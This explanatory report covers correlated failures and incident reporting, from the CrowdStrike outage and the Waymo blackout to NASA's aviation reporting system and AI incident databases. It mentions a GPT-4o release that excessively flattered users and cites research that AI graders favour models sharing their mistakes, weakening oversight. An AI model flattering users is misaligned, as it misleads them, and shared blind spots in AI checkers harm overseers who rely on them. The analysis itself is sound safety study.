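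Microsoft has since tried to shorten manual recovery. Jones (2025) reported Microsoft's plan for "quick machine recovery", a Windows feature that lets a computer download a repair over the internet when it can't start.

### Coordination without a commander

No single body ran the response across sectors. CrowdStrike published the repair instructions. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers, posted repair scripts, and exchanged information with Amazon and Google, whose clouds host other companies' Windows machines. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency passed on guidance and warned about criminals posing as support staff. The British government convened its emergency committee, COBR, and Australia used its National Coordination Mechanism, which brings officials together with the affected industries. The US transport secretary, Pete Buttigieg, pressed Delta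 Air Lines to provide meals, hotels and quick refunds.

Governments had national cyber response plans, but thousands of separate IT departments had to do the repairs. Officials also lacked shared information about the damage. Tully and colleagues knew of no public or private body in the US that could see in near real time which hospitals' systems were working. Without that information, nobody could send spare technicians to the hospitals that needed them most.

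### What a third backup is worth

To estimate how much common-mode failure weakens a set of backups, engineers use the beta-factor model, which comes from nuclear safety:

chance of total failure ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Here p is each system's chance of failure, n is the number of systems, and β (beta) is the share of failures that come from a shared cause. The term βp is the chance that a shared cause disables all the systems, and ((1 − β)p)ⁿ is the chance that they all fail from separate causes.

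Suppose an airline keeps three copies of its booking system, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If β, the share of failures that hit all the copies at once, is 0, all three fail together on one day in a million (0.01³). If β is 10%, the shared cause contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the separate failures contribute 0.009³, less than one in a million. All three then fail together on about one day in 1,000, a thousand times as often as when β is 0.

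| Number of systems | β = 0 | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

A fourth copy adds almost nothing when β is 10%, and two independent systems are about ten times safer than four similar ones. It is therefore worth lowering β, for example by running the backup on a different operating system, buying its security software from another company or updating it a day later. ECU Health had recently given clinical staff mobile phones, and many of them kept working during the outage, so nurses could use them to record medicines when the nearest computer was down. However, running two different systems costs more and can introduce new faults, because staff have to learn and maintain both.

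β is hard to estimate because common-mode failures are so rare that an organisation's own records contain little evidence about them. An airline that checked its records on 18 July 2024 would probably have found no day on which its security software had disabled both the main systems and the backups.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Software engineers once hoped to remove shared faults by having separate teams write the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by running 27 versions, written independently by students at two universities, on a million test cases each. Individual versions rarely failed, but several failed on the same case far more often than chance would predict, with up to eight failing at once. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

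Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. The larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

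Goel and colleagues reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that a model asked to grade others gives higher marks to those that make similar mistakes to its own. In both studies, some test questions have wrong official answers. Good models will agree on the right answer to these questions and be marked wrong together, which makes their errors look more alike than they are. Both studies also tested models that have since been replaced, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

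The degree of overlap matters a great deal for the health insurer described earlier, whose model makes 500 wrong decisions a day. Suppose a second model checks every decision and misses one error in 100. If the two models' errors are independent, about five wrong decisions get through each day. If the checker shares the blind spots that cause a tenth of the first model's errors, it misses all 50 of those and about five of the others. The checker still removes almost 90% of the errors, which may be well worth paying for, but the insurer would be wrong to expect 99%. Checks that work differently, such as a fixed rule, a database lookup or a clerk reviewing a random sample, are likely to share fewer blind spots.

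A backup model from another developer, running on another company's servers, probably won't go down at the same moment as the main model, even if it makes many of the same errors. The insurer could therefore switch to it when the main model is unavailable, though only a few companies supply the strongest models, and some of them rent computers from the same cloud providers. The insurer should be much more cautious about treating agreement between the two models as proof that a claim was handled correctly.

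### Staged rollout and its price

CrowdStrike's main reform was to release pattern files in stages, as it already did with new versions of its software. A file now goes first to a small test group, called a canary, and then to larger and larger groups, called rings. After each step the company waits and collects data, and it can withdraw the file if machines start crashing. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files, which would let an airline update its backups after its main systems. If the first ring had held 1% of the affected machines, and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before releasing the file more widely, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

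Releasing updates in stages delays protection. Security products need frequent updates to keep up with new attacks, as CrowdStrike (2024) pointed out, and machines in the last ring stay exposed while earlier rings test the file. Suppose staging delays an update by 24 hours for the average machine, and attackers break into one unprotected machine in a million each hour. Across 8.5 million machines, the delay would allow about 200 break-ins per update. If one update in 10,000 crashes every machine, staging with a 1% first ring prevents about 840 crashes per update on average. Staging is then worthwhile unless a break-in is more than about four times as harmful as a crash, which it may well be if attackers steal patients' records or spread through a network.

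How quickly a supplier should release an update depends on how urgent it is. A patch against an attack already under way may justify a faster release, with a canary stage of minutes. The file of 19 July was meant to gather information on possible new attack techniques, so waiting a day would have done little harm. Suppliers may still prefer speed, because customers bear most of the cost of a bad update. CrowdStrike's standard terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid. US judges have dismissed lawsuits by passengers and by shareholders, though Newsmax reported that Delta was pursuing most of its case over losses of about $500 million. CrowdStrike's market value, however, fell by $25 billion in 11 days.

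Other companies have made the same kind of mistake since. In November 2025, a small change at Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, made a configuration file larger than expected. The file spread across Cloudflare's network and caused crashes that disrupted the web for millions of people, as Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* describes. Companies that test code carefully may overlook configuration, and AI services have a lot of it, including the standing instructions a deployer gives a model and the settings of its safety filters.

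AI developers that run a model on their own servers can restore the previous version without visiting customers' machines, an advantage CrowdStrike lacked. A model installed on phones or in cars could be much harder to restore. Releasing in stages is also less reliable for AI, because a bad model may keep running normally. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company had first tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Monitoring would have revealed a crash in that group within minutes, but measuring how much users liked the model was unlikely to reveal excessive flattery.

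## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Many Waymo cars stopped at traffic lights that had gone dark, and some blocked buses, an ambulance and fire crews. The problem was that too many cars needed help from the same small team at the same time. The cars were following their instructions, and no faulty update had gone out.

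### From the first dark signal to the suspension

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request confirmation that it can go. The request goes to remote assistance staff in call centres, and the car waits until one of them replies.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours of the blackout. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose far above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for answers. Waymo didn't explain in the filing why the surge came so late. The sun had set a few minutes earlier, which may have contributed.

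The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency management departments. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reprints the San Francisco Chronicle's report on text messages it obtained between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. The timeline below also uses Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* for the start of the power cuts and Mission Local (2025) for Waymo's public announcement.

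| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals |
| 1:09 p.m. | The main power cuts begin |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation surge |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
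| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire engine |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Mawakana about the same fire |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| Shortly after 7:00 p.m. | Waymo announces the suspension |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |

Waymo suspended rides 55 minutes after the surge began and just over three and a half hours after the first fire crew was blocked. At 4 p.m., the company was still telling reporters that it was serving the city and monitoring the situation.

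The suspension did not clear the streets. The city received the most reports of stopped cars between 6 and 8 p.m., because cars already on the road still had to park or drive back to their depots through the traffic jams. News of the suspension also spread slowly. When Mawakana texted at 8:24, Lurie still had to ask whether the cars were off the roads. Waymo resumed service on Sunday afternoon, except in areas still without power.

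### How many cars were stuck

Waymo logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The CPUC defines such an event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, somebody had to collect the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such cases.

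SFCTA also mistakes stops for cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area at any time that afternoon or evening. Some stops were unrelated to dark signals, such as those by cars queuing in ordinary traffic, so the count of 1,593 stops overstates how often Waymo's rule blocked a street.

The city identified 42 separate robotaxi incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight from calls and staff reports, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved several robotaxis. In seven, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle waited 41 minutes. The count of 42 is too low because city staff were busy with the emergency and recorded only some of what they saw. The total time cars blocked lanes would be a better measure of the harm, but Waymo declined to disclose it at a city hearing on 2 March 2026.

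### Why a rule that is safe for one car blocked the streets

Early in its deployment, Waymo adopted the rule that a car unsure about a dark traffic light should wait for a person to check. On an ordinary day this takes a few seconds, a small delay compared with the risk that a wrong guess kills someone. The rule had worked during smaller outages, but it is safe only if someone answers quickly.

Waymo disclosed at the March hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, or more than 35 per person. That ratio works when cars need help at different times. The blackout was a common-mode failure, like those in the previous section, because many cars requested help at once for the same reason.

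In a simple model, such a system can fail abruptly. Suppose 800 cars are driving through a blackout, each reaches a dark signal every three minutes, and each request for help takes a staff member 30 seconds. If all 70 staff worked on these cars, they could answer 140 requests a minute. If the cars request help at one signal in ten, they send about 27 requests a minute and get answers almost at once. If they request help at every signal, they send up to 267 a minute, nearly twice what the staff can handle.

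A queue then grows until enough cars are stuck in it to bring new requests down to 140 a minute. At that point, 420 cars are moving and 380 are standing at intersections, each for about 2.7 minutes at a time. These numbers are illustrative, because Waymo has not published its real request rates. But in any system of this kind, the staff seem to have spare capacity until demand passes their limit, and soon afterwards a large part of the fleet is standing still.

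Conditions on the streets were probably worse than in the model, because a stopped car also delays the traffic behind it. Photographs from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first. A system that handles each car's request separately may not find the right order.

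In the model, Waymo could avoid the queue by nearly doubling its staff, which is expensive for a rare event, or by halving requests. Waymo chose to cut requests, and can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so they ask less often. An internal alert also tells staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, which should shorten the 55 minutes.

### How much should a car decide alone?

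William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them cross dark signals without a human check. The cars did cross more than 7,000 dark signals that day. By contrast, Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports calls for stricter regulation. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said that regulators should demand proof that an operator can handle an earthquake.

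Settling the disagreement requires knowing how often the human check prevents a mistake. If staff stop one dangerous crossing for every 10,000 they check, dropping the check for that day's 7,000 crossings would have allowed about 0.7 dangerous crossings on average, which might be acceptable to keep an ambulance moving. If they stop one in every 100, it would have allowed about 70. Waymo has this data but has not published it.

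Accounts of the cause also differ. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed, and Riggs blamed rules that require a connection. In its filing, Waymo mentions no such loss and attributes the delays to the volume of requests. A surge of requests could reach staff only over a working connection, so Waymo's explanation fits most of the evening better, although some cars may also have lost their signal.

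### What firefighters and dispatchers needed from Waymo

When a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, the crew can't ask a driver to move. They need a way to reach the company, and a way to move the car themselves if the company is slow to respond. It also helps if they can keep robotaxis out of the area. Waymo had arrangements for all three before the blackout, but each failed at least once that day.

Waymo runs a telephone hotline for emergency services. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. During this time, the dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. At the hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers to hotline calls. The hotline therefore failed for the same reason as the cars, when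 the city most needed it, which suggests that it should have its own staff.

The city had already had this problem on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline during an earlier emergency, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted. His texts helped again in December, but a fleet operator can't rely on a mayor to relay the location of each stopped car.

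Firefighters can try to direct a stuck car with hand signals and then speak to Waymo through the car's external speaker. If Waymo can't move the car remotely, it can hand over control so a firefighter can drive it away. Waymo knew of two cars that responders had moved on 20 December, while the city had records of at least four incidents. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, complained that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo replied that responders had asked to be able to move the cars and that it did not want them to be the usual solution.

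The city could also message robotaxi companies to avoid an area, and did so at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. for a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car was blocking the street anyway, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold trying to get it removed.

### The new rules and the Fourth of July

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the vehicles, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* states that companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and that police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. Local officials can also close an area to robotaxis electronically. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty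 Autonomous Trucks* adds that a company must direct its cars to leave such an area within two minutes, provide a manual override, and update its emergency plans every year.

Many of the calls in December would have violated the 30-second limit. The two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction to its cars. A car with stopped cars in front of and behind it can't obey, so the limit is most useful before a jam forms.

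The rules had been in force for three days when San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks drew more than 100,000 people. Dozens of Waymo cars clogged the streets and some lost power. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie wrote to the state that Waymo cars caused much of the disruption, and that the manual overrides for emergency services reportedly "did not work as designed". The city's transit agency apologised for serious failures that evening, so the jams had more than one cause. But the electricity grid was working this time and the cars still got stuck as a group, so a fix for blackouts alone doesn't solve the general problem.

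Waymo said it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. Some residents wanted its cars kept away from such events. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, accepted this as a short-term measure but said that people such as hospital staff would still need to travel.

A city supervisor later proposed fining companies whose cars impede emergency services (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed federal standards for the same problem. The city had already asked the CPUC in February to require emergency plans scaled to fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, covers topics including permit exemptions, airports and vehicles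 built without driver's controls, but not emergency plans.

Waymo still suspends service when many cars fail together. On 18 November 2026 it paused service in San Francisco again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

### What the federal crash reports miss

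The main federal source of data on automated vehicles is the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in June 2021. It covers named manufacturers and operators of automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, and of driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. These companies must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The 30-second window keeps companies from leaving out crashes in which the software gave up control just before impact.

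An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 relaxed the requirements:

| | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes, such as those with a death, a person taken to hospital or an inflated airbag | Report within one day of learning of the crash, update after ten days | Report within five days |
| Minor crashes of automated vehicles | Monthly report, whatever the damage | Monthly report if the damage exceeds $1,000 |
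| Driver-assistance crashes in which the only sign of severity is a towed car | Reportable | No longer reportable |

Compared with a one-day deadline, a five-day deadline gives a company time to write a fuller first report, but NHTSA may learn four days later about a fault that other cars on the road share.

The reports help investigators find patterns, such as repeated collisions of one kind, but they don't include the distance driven, so investigators can't use them to tell which company is safest. A company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles has half the crash rate of one with 20 crashes in 2 million miles, yet it looks worse in a simple count. The data also include crashes that other drivers caused, and companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some details as business secrets.

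For the blackout, the greater limitation is that the order covers only crashes. Companies do not have to report a car that blocks an ambulance for half an hour without hitting anything. California does collect stoppage reports, but Waymo claims confidentiality for the figures in its quarterly filings. It made the same claim about the blackout figures at a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, then published them voluntarily three weeks later. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) described the company as tight-lipped at the conference. The city has asked the CPUC to reject such claims because it can't plan for stopped cars without knowing where they stop and for how long.

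### What Cruise left out of its report

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and followed its fallback rule, which was to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and seriously injured her. In the blackout, Waymo's cars did harm by staying where they were. Neither rule is safe in every situation, so the software needs to establish what has happened before it chooses.

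Cruise met regulators the next day. Its first report to NHTSA left out the dragging, although many employees already knew of it. The DMV said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, but Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection may have prevented regulators from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that the staff had meant to deceive regulators, but blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

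On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, citing danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide. In 2024 it paid fines of $112,500 to the CPUC and $1.5 million to NHTSA, and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000 for submitting a false report. Losing the permit and the public's trust cost far more than the fines, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested over $10 billion.

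Regulators can also restrict one kind of driving and leave the rest of a service running. In November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported. Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May, but the DMV judged that those corrections had not worked. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its new corrections are effective.

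## Aviation's confidential incident reports and their copies in medicine and AI

Cruise's first report on its 2023 crash left out the most important fact. Since 1976, American aviation has had a system that encourages people to volunteer such facts. Pilots and others report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and they usually aren't punished. Hospitals have copied parts of the system, and people who want better reporting of AI failures often propose doing the same.

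### Why the reports go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had heard about the problem and said it didn't know what to do with the information.

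The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The agency can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots had little reason to report their mistakes to it, and their union said the FAA could not be the one to receive reports. The FAA then turned to NASA, which knows aviation but can't punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since then, with FAA funding.

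### From a pilot's mistake to an alert

Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction and crosses a runway where another plane is about to land, and a controller sends that plane around just in time. The pilot can report the event on a paper or online form. So can her copilot, the controller or a mechanic who saw it, because FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) opens the reporting system to anyone.

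NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. Two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the accident investigators, with the names attached in both cases. The runway report describes neither, so the analysts keep it, combine it with any others on the same event and may phone the pilot with questions. They then stamp the strip of the form with her name on it, return it to her as a receipt and keep no copy. They delete anything else that could identify her, enter the most useful reports in a public database and destroy the originals.

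If a report reveals a continuing hazard, NASA alerts whoever can correct it, but it can't order changes. After a 2023 alert about markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway, although the existing X met the standard. By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

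The pilot has two kinds of protection. A federal regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, bars the FAA from using her report, or anything derived from it, to punish her. But the FAA may still learn about the runway crossing from radar or the control tower. In that case it can find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
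- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove, with the stamped strip, that she reported within ten days of the violation or of when she should have known about it.

The finding that she broke the rules stays on her record. "Inadvertently" can also have a narrow meaning. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which a pilot lost the protection because his conduct, though not deliberate, was not inadvertent either.

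### An investigator that does not assign blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agency independent of the FAA, investigates accidents. Its investigations have no opposing parties and are not meant to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame", according to the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*. US law also prevents people who sue for damages from using the board's reports as evidence. An airline can therefore explain what went wrong with less fear that its explanation will decide a lawsuit, though courts and other agencies can still pursue it with their own evidence.

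The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations, but it can criticise the regulator, the FAA, more credibly than the FAA could criticise itself. It did so after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the board announced 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them addressed to the FAA. The causes it identified included a helicopter route that ran beneath the path of landing airliners and the FAA's failure to act on earlier warnings.

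### Warnings that did not prevent a crash

There had been many warnings. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial planes near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, about one for every 62 takeoffs and landings. In 85 of them, about one every two weeks, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told FlightGlobal that the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time".

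Pilots and controllers had also described the danger in reports. Homendy (2026) told Congress, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that several reporting systems held accounts of close calls around Reagan National Airport, some involving planes approaching the same runway. Some reports mentioned problems that later contributed to the collision, such as one controller handling both helicopters and airliners. The FAA's own rules required a yearly review of helicopter routes, but it could produce no record of one for Washington. After the crash, the FAA restricted the airspace at once and removed the dangerous stretch of the route within seven weeks. The fix was therefore feasible, but no one had decided to make it. A National Academies review in November 2026 still found some hazardous gaps, according to Daleo (2026), in *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety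 Concerns at Reagan National*.

The pattern may have repeated in New York. In March 2026 an Air Canada plane hit a fire truck that a controller had cleared to cross a runway at LaGuardia Airport, and two pilots died. In *Please do something*, Ellis and Hicken (2026) found at least a dozen reports about LaGuardia in NASA's system from the previous two years. One, from July 2024, described controllers clearing a plane to cross a runway while another was landing. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Washington, because airports all over the country generate reports of near misses and nobody had verified the details of the LaGuardia reports. NASA's system also receives thousands of reports a month, so its analysts may not have been able to tell LaGuardia from other busy airports before the crash.

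### How much safety came from reporting?

Flying has become far safer since 1976, but nobody can say how much of the gain came from reporting. NASA claims a part in several reforms, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary activity during critical phases of flight, and crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and question each other. NASA also concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

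Other improvements came at the same time. After the crash of TWA Flight 514, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when the ground is too close. The device and the reporting system both address the kind of error that caused that crash, so a later fall in such crashes can't show which of them worked. Better engines, radar and simulators also helped, and accident rates had been falling for years before NASA received its first report. The number of reports doesn't settle this either. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with statistics based on ASRS data alone, since a rise in reports may mean more danger or just more willingness to report.

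The strongest evidence for incident reporting is a series of individual repairs, such as the painted X, that can be traced to reports. This supports the modest conclusion that reports reveal hazards that would otherwise stay hidden. Whether anyone removes those hazards depends on people outside the reporting system.

### What hospitals fail to report

Most hospitals have an incident reporting system in which staff record errors and injuries. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services tested how much harm these systems capture by having doctors review the records of a sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, then checking whether the hospitals had reported the harm the doctors found. The results, published in 2012, showed that hospitals had captured about 14% of the harmful events. Staff had not thought there was anything to report in 61% of the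 events, and the other 25% were of a kind they usually reported but had missed. When the inspector general repeated the review with patients from October 2018, hospitals had still missed about half.

The number of harmful events found depends heavily on the search method. In 2011, David Classen and colleagues compared three methods on the same 795 patient records. Voluntary reports found four harmful events, automated indicators based on billing data found 35, and a structured review of the records found 354.

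Even when the reporting rate is low, a recurring hazard can come to light, because one report can be enough to reveal it. If staff report each event with a probability of 14%, a hazard that causes ten events has about a 78% chance of at least one report (1 − 0.86¹⁰). But this assumes that every kind of event is equally likely to be reported. The 61% figure suggests otherwise, because staff consistently overlook some kinds of harm, such as a drug reaction that looks like part of the illness. A hundred such events might produce no report. More forms or stronger legal protection would do little to uncover these cases, so somebody has to look for them in the records.

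### AI medical devices in the FDA's data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, while doctors may report voluntarily. Boris Babic and colleagues searched this data for AI-enabled devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 reports. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them. Those few products are unlikely to have posed almost all the danger. Some manufacturers probably report much more diligently than others, and some devices, such as home glucose monitors, have many more users.

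Many reports also contain too little information to be useful. Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices and judged that AI may have contributed to the reported problem in 108 of them, but they couldn't tell in another 148. The FDA's forms were not designed to record which version of the software was running or how the patients differed from those in the training data.

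Recall data are somewhat clearer, though they cover only faults that someone has noticed. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues studied 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

Gradual loss of accuracy is the hardest fault to notice. A tool that reads scans may get worse when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat older patients. Suppose a hospital uses such a tool on 10,000 mammograms a year, of which 50 show cancer. If the share of cancers it misses rises from 10% to 16%, it misses eight a year instead of five. Each miss looks ordinary, and three more a year could easily be chance. Across 200 such hospitals, misses would rise from 1,000 to 1,600 a year, too large an increase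 to be chance. Reports of single events would not reveal this decline. Someone would have to pool the hospitals' results and compare them with later diagnoses.

### Public databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, founded by Sean McGregor, borrows aviation's idea of learning from shared failures but not its methods. Anyone can submit a news report in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and volunteer and staff editors decide whether to include it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports in March 2025. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also draws on news reports, and by 2026 such databases listed thousands of incidents.

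Journalists rarely learn why a system failed, so an engineer who reads an entry may not learn how to avoid the same mistake. In 2023 the database's editors began to collect responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one. Richards and colleagues therefore think people can learn more from the database about who takes responsibility after a failure than about the failure itself. They point to one exception, the first death of a pedestrian hit by an automated car. Official investigators, including the NTSB, published detailed reports on the crash, and a researcher used these and other material to identify 24 sources of risk. This case suggests that people can learn detailed lessons from an AI failure when investigators have access to the evidence.

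News reports also miss whole categories of failure, such as the 20 trading errors that Gupta and colleagues found on regulators' websites but not in public databases. According to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, the news favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and widespread harm. Their larger objection is that a count of incidents mixes three quantities:

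recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded

Suppose a database lists 100 incidents with a type of chatbot in one year and 300 in the next. If journalists recorded 1% of incidents in the first year and 2% in the second, the true number rose from 10,000 to 15,000. If people also used the chatbots four times as much, incidents per use fell by more than 60%, even though the database's count tripled. An emergency service would still have 5,000 more incidents to deal with, so both the total and the rate are worth knowing.

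Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately, each over two periods, and comparing the trends. If use and harm per use both grow, they call the situation "escalating". If use grows but harm per use falls, they call it "mitigating". When the plausible range for an estimate spans a factor of more than 100, they do not classify it. This is more honest than giving a precise figure, though it may leave regulators without an answer on the harms they know least about. The comparison also works best if the share of harm recorded stays stable, which is doubtful after a lawsuit or scandal draws journalists to a subject.

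Their own test shows how much the measured increase depends on what counts as an incident. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of cases behind those entries rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase must come from three entries that each describe many cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

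### The argument for copying aviation

The case for an AI version of NASA's system depends on four premises: people can recognise an event worth reporting, they can report it safely, the same causes recur, and fixes reach everyone at risk. Each premise holds only partly for AI.

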